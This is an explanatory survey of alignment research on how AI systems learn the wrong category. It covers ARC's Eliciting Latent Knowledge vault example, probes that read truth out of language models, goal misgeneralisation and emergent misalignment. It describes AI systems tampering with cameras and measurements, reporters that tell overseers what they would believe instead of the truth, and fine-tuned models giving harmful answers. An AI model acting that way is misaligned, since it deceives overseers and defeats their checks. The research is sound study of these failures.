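Labels can overcome a prior that favours a more natural category over the intended one, but only if some of them are for *disputed cases*, which fall under one of the two categories and not the other. Suppose the prior favours the more natural category by 20 bits, or about a million to one, and one label in 100 is wrong. A correct label for a disputed case is 99 times as probable under the intended category, which is about 6.6 bits of evidence, so four such labels reverse the preference. If one case in 1,000 is disputed, the learner needs about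 4,000 labels to get four disputed ones.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells a story, possibly untrue, in which the training photographs include no cases that distinguish the intended category from a different one. Researchers train a network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classifies another 100 photographs from the same collection, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second 100 photographs couldn't reveal the mistake because the weather differed in the same way.

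Cases on which the intended category and a more natural neighbouring category disagree may be rare in training, but they can become common once a machine acts on its goal. If the neighbouring category includes something easy to produce that the intended one excludes, a machine that maximises the number of things in the neighbouring category will mostly produce that. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* relates this to Goodhart's law, and describes it as an argument that an approximate value function is "almost never good enough".

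### What draws the line

| Goal term | A more natural neighbour | Disputed case | What draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon | one isotope, carbon-12 | carbon-14 | Physics offers both lines, and an interest in chemistry selects one |
| jade | jadeite | nephrite | Human interest |
| weed | fast-growing plants of disturbed soil | radishes | Human interest |
| smile | anything with the shape of a smile | a smiley face made of molecules | Human interest, or a moral judgement if the goal is human happiness |
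| person | human being | chimpanzee | A moral judgement |

Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is radioactive. Elements and isotopes are both real kinds, and physics doesn't determine which of them a diamond maker should count. The choice matters little here. Carbon-14 makes up about one carbon atom in a trillion, though another isotope, carbon-13, makes up about 1.1%. If a machine counted only carbon-12 atoms bonded to four other carbon-12 atoms, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond wouldn't count ($1-0.989^5\approx0.054$). The machine would have a reason to purify its carbon, but it would still make diamonds.

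Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions and crystal structures. People use one word for them because both are tough, attractive and good for carving. If a machine's samples were all jadeite, a naturalness prior would favour the category "jadeite", which excludes nephrite. Samples of both minerals would rule out that category, but the next most natural one might be something like "green silicate that takes a polish", which includes serpentine, a common substitute for jade.

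Weeds have little in common as plants. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a dandelion can be a weed in a lawn and a crop in a salad bed. This definition is short, but it refers to people's wishes. A learner that looks for similarities among the plants themselves might settle on fast growth in disturbed soil, and so count radishes as weeds and pull them up.

In an example from Arbital, we know exactly which brain regions and abilities a chimpanzee has, including some capacity for planning and empathy but no complex language. We would still have to decide whether these are enough to warrant the concern we give to people. A machine that learned "person" from human examples would probably learn the human species, since the species is a much more natural category and fits every example. A change of ontology raises the same question, because any rule that rebinds "person"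 from whole human beings to brain regions and abilities implies an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not the designers thought about them.

### Smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the innate values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it.

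According to Yudkowsky, this reply confuses telling things apart with classifying them. The machine can know exactly how a molecular smiley face differs from a human one and still count both as smiles. In his example, the training data label three smiles "yes" and some frowns, cats and vehicles "no". The machine later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One classification groups the molecular faces with the smiles and another groups them with the cats, and both agree with every training label. Someone sorting paintings might prefer the first, since they would count the *Mona Lisa*'s painted smile as a smile. Hibbard wants the second because of what he hopes the machine will do.

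The smile shape that faces, paintings and molecules can share is arguably more natural than the same shape restricted to living human faces, so a naturalness prior could favour the classification Hibbard doesn't want. A system trained on human text has more to learn from than a few labelled faces, because people have written about many disputed cases, including this one. But learning the right category would not have saved the original plan, because Hibbard's goal was happiness, smiles are only a sign of it, and a powerful machine could produce real human smiles by surgery.

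### The argument that value words are unnatural

Yudkowsky generalised from such examples. He called a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of the person drawing it, and argued that most of the things people value for their own sake fall into unnatural categories. The argument has four premises:

1. People draw many categories in order to predict things, and another good predictor has reason to draw similar ones, whatever it wants.
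2. People draw the boundary of a value word partly according to what they want to promote or avoid.
3. What they want depends on many considerations, which together don't follow any single regularity in the world.
4. Some of these considerations make no difference in familiar cases, so labels for familiar cases carry no trace of them.

If all four are true, a naturalness prior will tend to favour a similar category over the intended one, and past examples will not correct this mistake.

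Yudkowsky supported the second premise with two imaginary poisons, one that destroys a kidney and one that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call the first dangerous and the second fatal. Both destroy an organ, and prediction alone doesn't require a major boundary between them. People draw that boundary because they care much more about brains than about kidneys. He thought the same could happen to an ordinary word like "paperclip" if a machine valued paperclips for their own sake. The ability to hold paper together would no longer settle whether a molecule-sized paperclip counted. That seems to stretch the premise, because a category can have a few borderline cases that depend on our values without being unnatural throughout.

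His example for the fourth premise is Terri Schiavo, an American woman who breathed for years after severe brain damage, kept alive by a feeding tube. A machine could not learn from labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether withdrawing the tube was murder, because nobody there had to consider such a case. This is convincing about the pictures but less so about everything the Greeks said and did, because their views on sleep, madness and the soul might contain some evidence of what they would have thought about her.

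### Values as functions of variables in people's models

The third premise leaves open whether the difficulty lies in the things people value or in how they combine them. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function whose inputs are mostly latent variables in that model. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, but not directly about molecules. They infer the things they care about from sense data.

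People also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Suppose a machine shows them pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They will rank a world low if they see mass graves on the news, but may not notice a genocide that no picture shows. The machine could then conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

A machine with a different world model has to work out what, if anything, the person's variables correspond to. Wentworth expects this to be possible for "tree", since even an alien could recognise the pattern and realise that examining one tree gives information about others. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, so it is unclear what a machine should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The machine may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, but the person's values may be undefined in its own. A commenter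 on Wentworth's post argued that no general rule should settle such cases from outside, because how to handle them depends on what the person would endorse.

Wentworth's account partly answers the argument from unnatural categories. The value function may be intricate, but if its inputs are natural latents, people and machines could share all of them. "Fatal" would then be an unnatural category defined in terms of these shared inputs.

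But a function of natural variables need not be natural itself. For example, heartbeat, breathing, brain-stem activity and cortical activity are four fairly natural yes-or-no variables. They have $2^4=16$ combinations, which can be sorted into "alive" and "dead" in $2^{16}=65{,}536$ ways. Before modern medicine, all four usually stopped at nearly the same time. If examples from that period cover only the combinations "all present" and "all absent", the other 14 are unlabelled and $2^{14}=16{,}384$ functions still fit. A naturalness prior would favour one that depends on a single variable, such as heartbeat, over one that weighs several.

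The shared ingredients still help a great deal, because fourteen answers would settle this function completely, whereas nobody could give an answer for every arrangement of molecules. But the number of combinations doubles with each new variable and exceeds a billion with 30, so a machine would have to predict most of the answers. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), calls this the value generalization problem, in which people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate. He argues that values have a generative structure, which would let a machine infer some of them from others. For example, someone who values a tool only for what it does will probably value a replacement that does the same. This approach is more promising for values that serve some further end than for the ends themselves, such as the one at issue in Schiavo's case.

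### Moral Twin Earth

Moral words are a hard case for a theory of reference because people who apply them differently still seem to mean the same thing by them. In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this to object to Boyd's causal theory, on which "right" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. In their thought experiment, that property on Earth is having the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, which is otherwise much like Earth, it is conforming to Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids some acts even when they would have better results.

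The theory implies that "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. If an Earthling says killing one person to save five is right and a Twin Earthling says it isn't, both could be speaking truly, each in their own language. As the blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) points out, this conflicts with the strong impression that they disagree about the same moral question. Putnam's case, where "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets, gives no such impression.

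Mark van Roojen replied in 2006 that if one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, "right" can refer to it on both planets, and at least one planet's moral theory is then mistaken. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended a similar answer in 2016, partly because it could explain why moral words, unlike many descriptive words, keep their reference despite such differences in use. On this view the intended category is the most natural one, and a machine that favoured natural categories might identify it better than its teachers do.

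That would help designers a lot, but only if some moral property is natural enough to outweigh large differences in use. Nobody has found a short definition of rightness in terms of physics, so Lewis's measure gives no reason to expect such a property. Giving naturalness more weight in general would be risky, because a strong enough preference for natural categories would also make "diamond" refer to carbon.

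Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" without relying on naturalness. He derives it from assumptions about what is actually reasonable and from radical interpretation, in which the correct interpretation makes a thinker as reasonable as possible. Roughly, if people on both planets blame those who do what they call "wrong", and blame is reasonable only for acts that really are wrong, then both words refer to wrongness. To use this account, a designer would first have to decide when blame is reasonable. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, doubts that Boyd's theory needed rescuing, arguing that it already contains an epistemic constraint on reference that protects it from the objection.

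A more practical objection is that even a successful theory of moral reference wouldn't settle what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, borrows an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because the foods that community likes all contain a certain chemical element. This doesn't give that community better taste. Similarly, if "ought" refers to the most natural candidate, we can still ask whether to act on that property or on the one that guides people on Moral Twin Earth.

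Clarke-Doane argues that treating naturalness as itself a reason for acting would not settle the question, because the other planet could have its own counterpart of naturalness, which would favour that planet's property. He applies the argument to every theory on which moral claims state facts, which makes it much more controversial than the example about taste. Designers need only the narrower point that if they discovered that "right" refers to some property they had never endorsed, they would still have to decide whether to build a machine that pursues it.

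### Keeping several readings

Designers can avoid relying on the prior to choose between neighbouring categories. Armstrong has proposed *concept extrapolation*, in which a machine works out the different ways it could extend a concept to new circumstances before doing so. When features that used to occur together no longer do, the machine keeps several readings of its goal and seeks guidance on the cases where they differ.

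In 2022, Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark that uses a version of the smiling-faces problem. The labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". Unlabelled images mix the two features, so a smiling face may have "SAD" written on it. An ordinary classifier might learn only the text, which is easier to recognise. The task is to use the unlabelled images to learn two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. One method is to train them together, penalising each for errors on the labelled images and the pair for agreeing on the unlabelled ones. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single mixed image.

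A machine that plans could apply its readings of a goal term to the predicted results of each plan. Hibbard's machine would find that its readings of "smile" differ on whether a galaxy of molecular faces counts, and could ask before making any. In the example with four signs of life, a machine would need an answer only for the combinations that its plans might produce. Some differences would need no answer. A diamond maker unsure whether heavier isotopes count could use purified carbon-12, which satisfies both readings at some extra cost.

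The method finds only the differences that its readings and data reveal. Two classifiers trained on the mixed images would separate text from expression, but both might count a realistic sculpture as a smiling face. Adding more readings helps, but with enough of them, the readings disagree about nearly every plan, and the machine has to ask constantly or do very little. The readings therefore still need to be ranked, and naturalness is a reasonable guide to which ones to consider first. The answers also have to come from people whom the machine has no incentive to influence, and those people may disagree, as Schiavo's husband and parents did for years in court.

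## Training a reporter to answer in human terms

Designers could train another component to answer questions about a machine's world model, instead of searching the model for "diamond". Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined this approach for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), using the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's many locks, motors and sensors. Part of it is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system looks for a sequence whose predicted video people rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show an old recording, may get the same rating as one that stops the thief.

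To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. ARC therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can check its answers only in easy cases, so they train it on recordings in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope it will still answer honestly where they can't check. Christiano and colleagues leave out borderline cases and ask only for answers that aren't plainly wrong.

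### Two reporters with the same training record

To see what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in space. The person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

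The *direct translator* works out the person's variables from the predictor's. It finds the diamond's position, checks whether this is inside the vault, and answers. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

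Both reporters give the same answers whenever a person can tell what happened, which covers every training case. In the vault example, the simulator corresponds to "whatever the teacher calls a strawberry", and here too a single mistaken label favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume there are no mistakes, because even then the two reporters fit the training data equally well.

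Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who plans the tampering can label cases that would fool an observer. If the camera's software has 100 flaws and the planner exploits one, an observer who thinks of only three others will miss it, and so will a reporter that simulates that observer. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 will get this case right but still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, though perhaps not as efficiently as training teaches it to the predictor. People could adopt the best predictive model that training can find, but it may have no variable for "diamond", so they would still face the original problem.

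So ARC looked for a prior that would favour the translator. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a predictor for which it would fail. ARC rejects the method if there is even one plausible failure, because it wants a method that works however the predictor turns out. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show that it would usually fail.

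### Where simplicity changes sides

The simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason about what they see, while the translator needs only a dictionary for a few concepts. A simplicity prior might therefore favour the translator. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of a person stays the same length.

Suppose the simulator takes 150 bits and the translator takes 20 bits for a small predictor, growing in proportion to the predictor's size:

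| Size of the predictor | Translator | Simulator | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 150 bits | $2^{130}$ to 1 for the translator |
| 10 | 200 bits | 150 bits | $2^{50}$ to 1 for the simulator |
| 100 | 2,000 bits | 150 bits | $2^{1850}$ to 1 for the simulator |

The lengths are equal when the predictor is 7.5 times its original size, since $20\times7.5=150$. Both reporters still answer every training question correctly, so the training answers don't show when the predictor reaches this size.

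The crossing point depends heavily on how fast the dictionary grows. If each tenfold increase in the predictor added only 20 bits, the translator would stay shorter than the simulator until the predictor was about 3 million times its original size. Christiano and colleagues concede that a dictionary from physics to everyday objects can't grow without limit, because the physical world has finite complexity. But the simulator could also be much shorter than 150 bits. If it could reuse the predictor's model of people and needed only 15 more bits, it would be shorter than the translator even in the top row.

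Their most precise example uses the Game of Life. The predictor tracks every cell, but the people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They know objects by size and behaviour, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes less extra description as they get larger. With large enough objects, the translator could be longer than the simulator.

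### Penalties on time and on late variables

A penalty on computation time might succeed where a penalty on length fails, because the simulator has to infer the causes of what the video shows, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer a single question, and the simulator may need much less computation if inference in the person's model is easy. The penalty would work if the training questions required inferences that were very hard for the simulator but took the translator almost no computation. It isn't clear that such questions exist. A question about an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues still found this penalty more promising than the one on length, because they couldn't rule out a set of questions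 that would make it work.

The translator can also answer earlier than the simulator. It can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber took the diamond, whereas the simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last. Designers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it permanently shows a safe diamond, and only later decides whether to steal the real one. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It will finish before the translator does, and its answer will be wrong if the robber steals the diamond.

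### Compressing the predictor

A translator depends on the details of one predictor. If it tests whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, changing how the predictor uses those variables turns its answers into nonsense. The simulator reads only the actions and video, so it works with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter for working with many predictors, which amounts to rewarding it for helping to compress the predictor. If a reporter gives sensible answers with only a few predictors, it takes fewer extra bits to specify the actual one.

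In the invented example, suppose the largest predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the translator shortens that description by 3,000 bits while the simulator doesn't shorten it at all. The translator's total is $2{,}000+7{,}000=9{,}000$ bits and the simulator's is $150+10{,}000=10{,}150$, so the prior now favours the translator. A simulator would gain nothing by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other, because the stored description adds as many bits as it saves.

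The method fails when the predictor is large but simple to describe, such as a simulation of countless atoms that follow a few laws. If the predictor takes only 1,000 bits to describe, the simulator's total is at most 1,150 bits. A translator of 2,000 bits alone exceeds that total, so the method favors the simulator.

The translator might be compressible. Designers could describe a diamond as something rare, hard and sparkly that occurs in the earth's mantle, rather than define it in terms of quarks. A search would then find the function of the predictor's variables that best fits these facts. This resembles Arbital's matching by description, except that the machine learns the description. The search would have to use a family of functions that excludes the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether such a family exists.

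### Consistency across cases

The simulator's answers may each look reasonable on their own but not when taken together. Suppose some plans read one memory location over and over, which can corrupt the camera's software in a way people don't understand. For these plans, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People assign about 1% to each event, so when they see the diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally probable as rival explanations.

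The simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25% of runs and a successful defence in about 25%, but both together in well under 1%. Independent events with these frequencies would coincide in about 6% of runs. The translator would report tampering in 49% of runs and a successful defence in 1%, without this unusually low overlap. Designers could penalise a suspiciously low overlap between the two reports.

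A reporter could avoid this by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them until they pass the checks. It would need to find where people's expectations are wrong, but a model twice the size of the person's might be enough, even if the predictor were a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They suspect that some false set of answers will always pass, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, without any prior.

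### The prize proposals

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas and paid $274,000 for 56 of the 197 proposals it received. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* pair each main type of proposal with a counterexample. Four of them show how varied the escape routes are:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the predictor's state so that it no longer reveals the video | The simulator needs the video | The compressor could run the simulator itself and store only its conclusions |
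| Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state | True answers carry useful information | The reporter could send a code through claims nobody can check, such as what is on the far side of the moon |
| Require similar answers whenever the predictor's state is similar | If a robber raises a screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | A predictor might store sentences, and adding "not" changes the state slightly but the meaning completely |
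| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, then check that the other answers follow | The translator reads the variables that cause other events | The reporter could treat the edit as a coded message and simulate a person imagining the change |

A more promising proposal is to train a series of reporters for gradually larger predictors, and to penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. In the invented example, enlarging the predictor by 10% adds 10% to the dictionary. Extending the dictionary takes fewer bits than writing a 150-bit simulator until the dictionary reaches 1,500 bits. The reporter would therefore switch to the simulator when the predictor is 75 times its original size, instead of 7.5 times. Steps of 1% would postpone the switch until the predictor is 750 times its original size.

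This depends on the predictor changing smoothly. A Game of Life predictor that tracked cells might begin to track gliders as well, giving the new method little weight at first. The translator would need a whole new dictionary at once, and if that took more than 150 bits, adding a simulator for the new method would take fewer. The resulting reporter would be honest about only some of what the predictor represents.

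If Christiano and colleagues had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would then need to be honest about a given danger. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Could a few labels settle everything?

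*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, questions whether any automatic method could be guaranteed to answer hard cases correctly using labels for easy ones. It considers a method that uses correct labels for a limited set of easy cases to find a reporter for one yes-or-no question. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake. It must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The post assumes, in the method's favor, that some simple function of the predictor's internal state meets these requirements.

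The new "yes" answers are certain to be right, so designers could add them to the labels and repeat the process, training another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and finding another reporter. If they can always find a suitable predictor, they can continue until they have settled every case.

The post argues that this is implausible because some of those cases depend on what people value. Suppose a reporter is asked whether a dog is healthy after surgery, and one plan would turn the dog's body into its mirror image. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. A diamond would be just as good after the same treatment. The labels cover only plain facts about familiar cases, not what people want from dogs or diamonds. A reporter would seem to need that missing information to stop before reaching such cases. The post concludes,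 without proving it, that no method can offer both guarantees from a narrow set of labels.

Several commenters objected to the repetition. In one counterexample, the reporter must judge whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the labels cover simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. If a longer essay ends in a space, the reporter deletes the space and classifies the rest. Each round can handle essays with one more space at the end, so the process keeps improving but never reaches an ordinary essay of 100,001 characters. The post's authors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as settling a fixed share of the remaining cases each round.

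Others objected that repeating the process adds no evidence, so the labels support no more after 100 rounds than they did at the start. The authors accepted this but replied that the rounds might be steps in calculating what the labels imply, which leaves open how much they imply. Near-certainty about each new label isn't enough either. If each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 of them are all right is only 37%. The authors suggested combining reporters trained on different sensors, but a commenter pointed out that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, because both depend on the same laws of physics.

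The commenter with the Hungarian essays also offered an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. Take two situations with the same easy labels but different correct answers to some further case. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" in both. The authors replied that this argument would also rule out ordinary machine learning, which works. But ordinary learning doesn't guarantee that a "yes" is never wrong, so their reply doesn't answer the argument against a method that does.

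ARC needs less than the post's method would provide. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and a planner could choose a plan for which the answer is clearly "yes". People also can't label many unambiguous cases, such as a stolen diamond replaced with a perfect fake. Designers would still have to train the reporter to recognise ambiguous cases, and the post's argument is strongest on this point.

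### Reading answers out of language models

Researchers have tested simple reporters on language models, using questions with known answers. The usual reporter is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) into a probability that a statement is true.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe without any labels from people and so gives it no human mistakes to copy. It turns each question into a statement with the answer "yes", $x^+$, and one with the answer "no", $x^-$. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities $p$ minimise

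$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The bracketed term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other term discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

A year later Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that truth is only one of many features that satisfy this formula. Let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions diamonds and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ has zero loss, though it ignores the correct answer to the question. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into the text, the method could find a probe for Alice's opinion instead of the truth. Such a probe is a small human simulator that the consistency requirement does not rule out.

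Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested probes on "quirky" models, which they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Over 12 datasets, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the models had only recently learned to give wrong answers, and the questions were ones that people understand well, so translating the models' concepts into human ones was probably simple.

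*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, studies a problem closer to the vault example. In each of its four text datasets, several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred, and a model learns to predict them. The task is to separate cases where the outcome really occurred from cases where tampering made every measurement positive. The best methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

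Newer work tests probes on more recent models and in a wider range of conditions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, though the main challenge is still to find patterns that hold on questions people can't check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, so a reporter can become unreliable even when the category is familiar.

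Christiano and colleagues warned that when translation is complicated, a reporter can in effect make up the structure that researchers are looking for. *MechELK* (2026) checks for a related error by measuring how often a method claims to find hidden knowledge where there is none. It tests three open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The materials include 1,200 factual questions for quirky models and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, many of which tempt models to repeat common human errors. TruthfulQA is useful here because a human simulator and a direct translator should often disagree on it.

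*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to act as the reporter, whereas earlier projects trained a separate decoder to interpret activations. The persona can use the model's own internal states, which gives it better access to what the model represents. But even with full access, it could still learn to give whatever answer its trainers would believe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to solve that problem directly. During training, the model sees labels from evaluators of different quality and is told how good each evaluator is. After training, designers ask it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize proposals, in which each label comes with a number for how careful its evaluator was. It objected that a model may learn how the labels were produced,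 including how the numbers relate to the evaluators. Because no real evaluator had the number for "ideal", the model might treat that number as a recording error and answer as an ordinary evaluator would.

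## Which categories trained networks pick out

In the vault example, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer to every training question, so those questions can't determine which of them training will produce. Training has an implicit prior, because it reaches some functions much more easily than others.

There are $2^{128}$ functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output, and most of them have no pattern. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave a small network random parameters many times and recorded which function it computed each time. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. Researchers call this *simplicity bias*.

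What is simple for a network may not be simple for people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People went by shape in about 96% of their decisions, but ResNet-50, a standard image network, did so in only 22%. Shape and texture both fit its training photographs, in which cats had the outlines and the fur of cats, but texture was the more natural basis for a category for this network. This preference can change. Training on repainted photographs, whose texture no longer predicted the label, raised the figure to 81%, and Google's much larger ViT-22B reached 87% in 2023.

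### When training prefers a less accurate solution

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that simplicity bias can favour a solution that fits the data worse, as well as break ties between solutions that fit equally well. They rely on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

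Suppose a network could settle in a region $\mathcal U$ of its parameter space, around a simple but misaligned solution $u$, or in a region $\mathcal V$, around a complex but aligned solution $v$. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner gives $\mathcal U$ a weight $Z_n(\mathcal U)$, where

$$-\log Z_n(\mathcal U)\approx n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n.$$

Here $\ell_n(u)$ is the average loss on the examples, and $\lambda(u)$, the *local learning coefficient*, measures complexity. It is low when the solution lies in a broad, flat basin, where many nearby settings work almost as well. The cost of inaccuracy grows in proportion to $n$, but the cost of complexity grows only with $\log n$. If $v$ has an average loss lower by $\delta$ and a coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as

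$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\delta}.$$

With invented values of $\delta=0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda=20$, the misaligned solution leads until about 20,000 examples, after which the aligned one takes over.

If both solutions fit equally well, $\delta$ is zero and the aligned one never overtakes the simpler one. In Watanabe's theory, the odds in favour of the simpler solution then grow roughly as $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, so more examples of the same kind favour the simpler category more strongly, whether or not it is the intended one. Under Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, a million labels that fit both "diamond" and the 2030 category leave the odds between them unchanged.

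The theory describes a Bayesian learner, but networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of parameters in small steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which small transformers (the type of network behind language models) behaved similarly to a Bayesian learner, approaching a simple general solution before moving to a more complex one that memorised their training tasks. The experiment gives only limited support for a claim about goals. The coefficient also depends on both the data and the solution, so nobody can calculate it from the definition of "diamond".

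### Agents that took the other goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, contains the classic demonstration involving a goal. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels full of obstacles. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. The failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

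"Run to the right" was probably easier to learn because it doesn't require recognising a coin. Other preferences have no such explanation. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, which suggested that colour was more natural to it than shape. In 2023 Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They found that the agents detected the target through one particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference, so which categories were natural to an agent depended partly on chance.

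The agents had learned only from their games. A language model starts further training with a huge stock of concepts from human writing, which could help it learn the intended category or could add many competing categories that it might learn instead.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazis or offered dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

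Training on either of two comparison datasets had no such effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The answers in the two insecure-code datasets were identical, so the difference must lie in what they implied about an assistant that would give them. A person would probably describe the original dataset as "insecure code", but the network's behavior fitted something closer to "what a malicious assistant would do".

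In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the areas produced broad misalignment on 44 test questions, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned in much the same way, so the misalignment was not just a loss of learned refusals.

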